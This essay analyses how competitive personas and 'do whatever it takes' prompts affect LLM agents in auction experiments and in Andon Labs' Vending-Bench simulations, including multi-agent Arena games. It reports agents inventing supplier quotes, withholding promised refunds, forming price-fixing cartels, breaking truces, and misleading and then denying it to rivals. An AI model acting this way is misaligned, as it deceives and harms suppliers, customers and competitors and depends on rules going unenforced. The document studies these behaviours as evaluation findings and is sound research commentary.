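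In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's best bid is therefore what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. If the item is worth 60 to a bidder, bidding 70 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding 50 changes the result only if it makes the bidder miss a profitable win.

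All a ruthless character could add to this is bidding above its value to make a rival pay more. That earns the bidder nothing and risks winning at a price above its value. A bidder with a value of 60 who always bid 100 against two truthful rivals would win every time and lose an average of 6.7.

### Models told only to make a profit

The effect of a competitive persona depends partly on how the model bids without one. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told five models that their top priority was to maximize expected profit, and gave them no personalities. Three copies of the same model bid against one another in single auctions, with private values from 0 to 49. The table shows how far their bids were from optimal, as a percentage of the average optimal bid.

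| Model | First-price: average error | Usual direction | Second-price: average error | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | Too high | 9% | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | Too high | 10% | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | Too high | 3% | Too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | Too low | 55% | Too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | None | 0.2% | None |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini already bid too high in first-price auctions, so a persona that made them keener to win would probably reduce their profits. In the example above, if all three bidders bid a quarter too much, the one with a value of 60 still wins 36% of the time, but its average profit falls from 7.2 to 3.6. In the haggling experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 often asked for too little, and a tough persona could correct that.

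GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, bid almost perfectly. A persona that changed the model's bids could only reduce its expected profit against rivals that also bid optimally.

In second-price auctions, a competitive persona might help GPT-4o or Gemini by offsetting their tendency to bid too low, but the gain would be small. In the example, bidding 10% below one's value reduces expected profit by only about 3%.

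Models sometimes talk about profit while making a bid that reduces it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines the plans that models wrote before bidding in second-price auctions. In one, GPT-4o had a value of $14 and bid $14.50, explaining, "Bid slightly above my value to maximize profit if I win." Any additional auctions it won by bidding the extra 50 cents would lose money. A more common mistake was to bid below value to keep a profit margin, as one should in a first-price auction. This was the main idea in 63% of Gemini's plans and 38% of GPT-4o's. The frontier models in the study mostly worked out or stated the right rule, which is to bid exactly one's value.

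Eagerness to win probably costs bidders the most when the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows exactly how much. The highest bidder then tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, a problem known as the winner's curse. Even GPT-5-mini's average error was about 30% in first-price auctions of this kind. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* likewise found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid aggressively when their valuations were high and suffered from the winner's curse, although they shaded their bids somewhat.

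### A reminder about winning

The closest test of a competitive attitude is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. The object was worth the same amount, *v*, to both agents every time. After each auction, the agents learned what bid would have been enough to win, and they could write notes for the next round.

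Every agent's prompt made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies, including aggressive ones. The prompts differed only in which of two true statements they included as a reminder. Some pairs of agents read that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when they win, while other pairs read that higher bids make winning more likely.

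The agents reminded about winning bid roughly the full value and earned an average of 0.006*v* per auction, while those reminded about payments earned 0.115*v*, about 19 times as much. The two agents' profits add up to *v* minus the winning bid, so the average winning bid must have been about 99% of the value with the reminder about winning and 77% with the reminder about payments.

The result is based on 12 runs per prompt and doesn't show what one bidder would gain by changing its own prompt, because both agents in a pair always had the same reminder. An agent reminded about payments would earn almost nothing against a rival that bid the full value every time. If the rival stayed at 77%, an agent that bid 80% would win every auction and earn 0.20*v*, at least until the rival reacted. The payoffs thus resemble those of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that can chat may openly agree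 to bid low. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes models that formed cartels in simulated trading after being told only to maximize profit.

In a related experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products, sometimes with different prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect its profits. The other suggested aggressive options and said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Two agents with the profit prompt charged more and earned more in total than two with the undercutting prompt. But when each agent had a different prompt, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more.

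A firm might not gain by switching to the undercutting prompt, even if it beat its rival, because the rival would also behave differently. Agents with the profit prompt charged less against an undercutter than against each other.

In the pricing experiment, an agent's written notes also had a small effect on its prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence from another run. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price, and aggressive sentences about undercutting lowered it, in both cases by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge.

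In 2026, they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit prompt, and again found prices well above the competitive level. They didn't repeat the auctions, so a single reminder may affect newer models less. Shah and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study that bids were "not very sensitive to naive prompt changes". But their main experiments used single auctions, while the GPT-4 agents bid over 300 rounds, so a small difference in opening bids could grow as the agents reacted to each other.

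### Goals and personas in auctions with many items

Bidders with a limited budget for several items also have to choose which ones to pursue. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced AucArena, an early test of this. It uses English auctions, in which bidders openly raise the price until only one remains. Each item's resale value is twice its starting price, but the bidders' estimates of that value are 10% too high, so a bidder that wins an item at its full estimate loses money.

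A bidder can win more items and still make less profit. In one comparison, four people took turns bidding against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo for ten items, with a budget of $20,000 each. When the cheapest items came first, GPT-4 Turbo won an average of 5.0 items and made $7,525. The people won 3.8 items but made about $10,860, apparently because they saved money for the more valuable ones. The exact figures mean little because so few people took part.

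Chen and colleagues also told two bidders to maximize profit and two to win as many items as possible. With budgets of $30,000, the profit bidders concentrated on expensive items and the others on cheap ones. With only $10,000, the profit bidders competed more for the cheap items, which gave the item bidders a chance to take some of the more profitable ones. The results cover the winning bids but not the profit under each goal, so they don't show how much money the item bidders gave up by trying to win more items.

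*HARBOR* (Jiang, Xiong and Liu, 2025) measured profit with and without a persona. Three agents bid for ten houses in ascending auctions. Each persona was a type of buyer who preferred certain houses, such as a first-time buyer or someone moving to a smaller home. The main agent earned 34.6% of the greatest possible profit without a persona and 31.8% with one. The greatest possible profit is what it would have made by winning every house at its starting price.

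Jiang and colleagues conclude that the persona distracted the agent from profit, but the difference is so small that it is weak evidence for this. When three different personas rotated among the three agents, two agents earned about 32% and the third only 23.6%. Each experiment ran just five times, so chance could easily produce the smaller gap between agents with and without a persona. The personas were also not ruthless, and a cutthroat bidder might not care which house it won.

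A menu of tactics made a larger difference. It listed three reasons to raise a bid, including draining rivals' budgets, and three reasons to quit, such as a shrinking profit margin. An agent that already knew its rivals' personas earned 26.2% without the menu and 35.8% with it, while both rivals earned less. Draining a rival's budget is ruthless and can help when more items remain, but the menu also gave the agent clear reasons to stop bidding, much like the walk-away price that helped NegoMate in the MIT competition.

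*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) tells a model acting as the seller in a second-price auction to be a "risk-seeking decision maker" when it sets the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. A reserve that is too high leaves the object unsold, just as an unyielding seller loses deals in haggling. With two bidders whose values range from 0 to 100, and an object worth nothing to the seller, a reserve of 50 brings in 41.7 on average. A reserve of 80 brings in 29.1, less than the 33.3 the seller would get with no reserve.

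### A test of ruthless bidders

These experiments don't compare a cutthroat bidder with a neutral one in otherwise identical auctions. Such a test would take little computing. The same model could bid in a first-price auction with a plain prompt, a bare instruction to maximize profit, a cutthroat persona, a gentle persona, and an instruction to win as often as possible. Its two rivals could be programs that always bid two thirds of a random value. Because their rule is known, researchers could calculate the expected profit of every bid, as in the first table, without running thousands of auctions to average out luck.

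Repeating the test in a second-price auction would show whether the ruthless persona adjusts its bids to the rules or simply bids more. If the item is worth 60 to the bidder, a ruthless bidder maximizing profit would bid 40 in the first-price auction and 60 in the second-price auction, while one trying to beat the others might bid 55 and 75.

A further version could separate the persona's effect from mistakes in arithmetic. The prompt in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) lists several bids with the chance of winning for each, and gives the formula for expected profit. If a model chose the most profitable bid under a plain prompt but a higher bid when told to be cutthroat, the persona would be causing the loss in expected profit.

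## Profit at any cost in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine for a year and tells them to "do whatever it takes" to maximize their final bank balance. The prompt sets a ruthless goal but doesn't assign a ruthless personality, so the model has to infer what "whatever it takes" permits. Marks and colleagues' example of Claude Opus 4.6 running a business comes from a test of this kind.

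The first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), tested whether a model could keep doing simple jobs over a long period, and the models' performance often deteriorated. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, a model starts with $500. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them to haggle and order, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

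Some simulated suppliers are dishonest and quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch. Honest suppliers also charge as much as they can, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* therefore classifies the test as a measure of reliability over long tasks, so a high score mostly reflects competence.

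Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls "do whatever it takes" the model's only instruction, but the prompt also names the agent Charles Paxton, makes profit its primary goal and includes a warning that only its bank balance will count. The goal and the warning already encourage the model to pursue profit, so the phrase may add little.

### Several machines at one location

In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same place. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. Customers nearly always pick the cheapest option. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents know their rivals are AIs but see only human names, so they can't tell which model they are dealing with.

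An agent can also report a rival to the management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report gets the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervenes.

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 running a vending machine alone, though TechRepublic presents that figure as the result of a competition. In the competitive Arena games of July 2026, it averaged about $7,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about $3,200. The table lists solo and competitive scores separately. Most of its data comes from two Andon Labs sources, the company's leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

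| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six games, broke 11 truces |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – | Invented quotes, joined cartels |
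| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Paid refunds, broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – | Invented quotes, withheld refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

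The two Arena groups faced different rivals, so their balances are comparable only within a group.

Honest models appear at both the top and the bottom of the table. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, though Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 behaved very differently but finished within $500 of each other.

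Each average comes from only five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance could easily account for the $1,563 difference between the two models, whether those margins are standard deviations or standard errors.

The Arena at least puts models in the same games. Opus 4.7 earned about 45% more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a machine alone, but GPT-5.5 earned more when they competed. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 refunded none. Opus 5 earned 16% more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but slightly less in their shared games. Models can collude with rivals or betray them only in the Arena, and the two more ruthless models lost their lead there.

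### Refused refunds

Refusing refunds is the easiest of the three main kinds of misconduct to measure in dollars. According to Claude World, a customer in one run named Bonnie wrote to Opus 4.6 about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her $3.50 but never sent it, reasoning that the time spent on further emails would be worth more than that. At the end of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars.

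That is the model's own estimate. Even a saving of $900 would be only about a third of Opus 4.6's lead over the previous record holder, Gemini 3 Pro, which had averaged $5,478.

Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games, according to TechRepublic, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If the second figure also covers six games, as it seems to, Opus 5 saved about $108 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5.

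Refusing refunds may also hurt the simulated business less than it would a real shop, which would probably lose customers if it never refunded anyone. Andon Labs doesn't list the machine's reputation among the things that influence sales, and in one run Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

### Invented quotes

Lying to suppliers could be worth much more, because purchase prices affect every sale. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but wrote to a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price.

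The saving was 35 cents a can, or 26%. At an assumed price of $2.50, profit per can would have risen from $1.15 to $1.50, or 30%. Over a thousand cans, the saving comes to $350, about three times what Opus 5 saved on refunds in an average Arena game.

In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied every price on a list of real prices by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. If the supplier had matched them all, the goods would have cost about a fifth less.

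But the benefit of a lie is how much it lowers the price compared with what an honest buyer would have paid, and nobody has measured the honest price. Opus 5.5 could have asked the new supplier for $1.00 without claiming that another supplier charged that. The supplier might have agreed, or might have offered $1.10, in which case the lie was worth 10 cents a can instead of 35. Andon Labs treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation, and a model can do well without going further. GPT-6 Astra told no lies and made more money than any other model on the leaderboard.

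Some lies also saved less money than you would expect from the discount. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month and bought from no one else. It was already buying from other suppliers, and it placed just one more order with this one. If that order was for 500 units at an original price of $1 each (both figures are guesses), the lie saved $200.

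### Cartels and broken truces

Models can fix prices only in the Arena, so price-fixing did not add to the balances they earned alone. Opus 4.6 got all three of its rivals to agree to the same prices, $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it some at markups of 22% to 75%, which is hard trading but arguably not misconduct. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so some simulated months later.

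The gains from a cartel can be large. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a price-fixing agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Suppose two vending machines stock cans that cost $1.00 each and normally sell them for $2.00. Customers buy 40 cans a day whatever the price, and always from the cheaper machine if there is one.

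| Invented figures | Price at A | Price at B | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $2.00 | $2.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Cartel, prices up 34% | $2.68 | $2.68 | $33.60 | $33.60 |
| A breaks the agreement | $2.60 | $2.68 | $64.00 | $0 |
| Price war | $1.20 | $1.20 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The cartel raises both sellers' profits by 68%. If real customers bought fewer cans at the higher price, it would still raise profits unless sales fell by about 40% or more. Because it helps the rival just as much, it can't give its organizer a lead.

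The incentive to break the agreement is the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Compared with keeping the agreement, A gains $30.40 on the day it undercuts B, then loses $29.60 on every day of the price war that follows. Breaking the agreement is profitable if the rival is slow to notice or the year is about to end.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. We can't tell how much each breach earned without knowing when it happened and how the rivals reacted. But Opus 5 finished roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol over six games, so breaking more truces evidently didn't bring it any large advantage.

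Cartels didn't obviously make the group rich either. In the July games, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel every time, and the three models finished with a combined total of about $17,600. In September, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 competed without colluding and finished with a combined total of about $26,600. The September models were mostly stronger, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, ordinary differences in skill outweighed whatever the cartels earned.

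### Less deception and less money

Andon Labs gave Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, the same instruction and found none of the deception and power-seeking it had reported for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. It also earned much less than earlier Opus models when it ran its business alone, and it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. At first, these results seem to show that ruthless models earn more.

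Most of the causes that Andon Labs lists have nothing to do with scruples:

- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6's entire average balance.
- It often left the machine mostly empty.
- In the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped, writing about "premium positioning".
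- It rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run and piled up overlapping notes.

Supplier prices are a further cause, and honesty might explain them. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and it invented quotes. On an item that sells for $2.50, paying $1 instead of $2 triples the profit, so this difference could be worth more than all the refunds and truces together. It is unknown how much of the difference came from lying and how much from persistence. Andon Labs says the best models get good prices through persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers, and an honest buyer can do both.

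Andon Labs also reran Opus 4.8 with a lower limit on its reasoning, and it earned considerably more, though still less than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory, so it had to replace older text with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. The model and its instruction were the same in both cases, so much of the shortfall probably came from poor memory.

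A later model's results make the link between good conduct and low profits look even weaker. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had partly returned to the ruthless behavior of earlier models. It lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games, it was the only model to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 joined when invited, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them, and when it ran a business alone, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning.

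Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 colluded in every game. Opus 5.5 also earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5 when each ran the business alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain that gap, because that version has no rivals to collude with.

### Whether training blunts the instruction

The effect of telling a model to do "whatever it takes" changed a great deal from release to release. Anthropic's training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 apparently removed some of the behavior that the phrase had produced in earlier models. Incompetence is another possible explanation for Opus 4.8, since a model that falls for scams and forgets to fill its machine may also be worse at scheming.

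The restraint was also selective. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that whether a model refuses an act depends on how easily others could detect it, since a quiet price agreement is harder to spot than outright fraud. It warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

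OpenAI's models moved the other way. GPT-6 Sol, tested in September, is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When it tested Opus 4.6, Andon Labs suggested that the cause may be that developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for achieving goals, and less as helpful assistants. This is plausible, since the Qwen buyer described earlier learned to bluff from such a reward. But OpenAI and Anthropic both use reward training throughout, and it evidently leads to different behavior in different models.

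The reasons models gave for behaving well also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 mostly cited the risk of punishment when it declined, and it once skipped a deal because it was "probably against the rules". Such restraint depends on the model believing that someone will enforce the rules, and nobody enforces them in the Arena.

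Believing that it is in a simulation can make a model behave better or worse. Fable 5 thought it reasonable to skip a payment to customers who were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what penalties the designers had programmed in, and behaved better. People who would never cheat a supplier will lie in a board game, and a model that takes the vending business for a game may likewise treat deception as allowed. It could then behave less ruthlessly in a real shop, though that isn't safe to assume.

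Anthropic's own tests rank the models differently from Andon Labs's. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as equivalent in its safety results, but Andon Labs found Fable 5 clearly worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview among the models that deceived. TechFeed notes a similar contrast for Opus 5, which Anthropic had announced as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both sides may be right about what they measured, since a model can deceive rarely in general but often when a prompt rewards only money.

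Fable 5 may be more prone to forming cartels than Opus 4.8, but the evidence is uncertain. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed them in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

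### The missing milder prompt

All of these comparisons are between different models, which vary in ability as well as in how ruthlessly they act. Measuring the effect of "do whatever it takes" would require running the same model with that phrase and with a milder one. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

The closest comparison is a small, real vending business that Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run in Anthropic's office in 2025. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a prompt that tells the model to generate profits by stocking popular products and warns it against going bankrupt. Vending-Bench 2's prompt has the same sentence about popular products but adds the pressure to maximize. The shop also had an older model and real customers, so either of these, rather than the prompt, could explain any difference in conduct.

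TechRepublic mentions a related result from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AIs. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. This suggests that an instruction about conduct can restrain models, but it doesn't show how that restraint affects their performance.

A vending test could measure how these instructions affect profit. The same model would run the business under three prompts: an instruction to make a profit, an instruction to do whatever it takes, and the second instruction with a ban on lying, collusion and withholding refunds. If single runs vary by about $2,000, five runs per prompt would reliably detect only differences of about $3,500 or more. Fifty runs per prompt would detect differences of about $1,100. Each simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so fifty runs under each prompt would cost about $15,600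 in total.

Even then, refunds are too small to show up, but researchers can total them directly from the records. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that researchers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded, and cites work that attributes gains and losses to particular actions. The records alone wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of an invented quote. Researchers could rewind the simulation to just before the email, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, and have the model ask for the same price without the lie.
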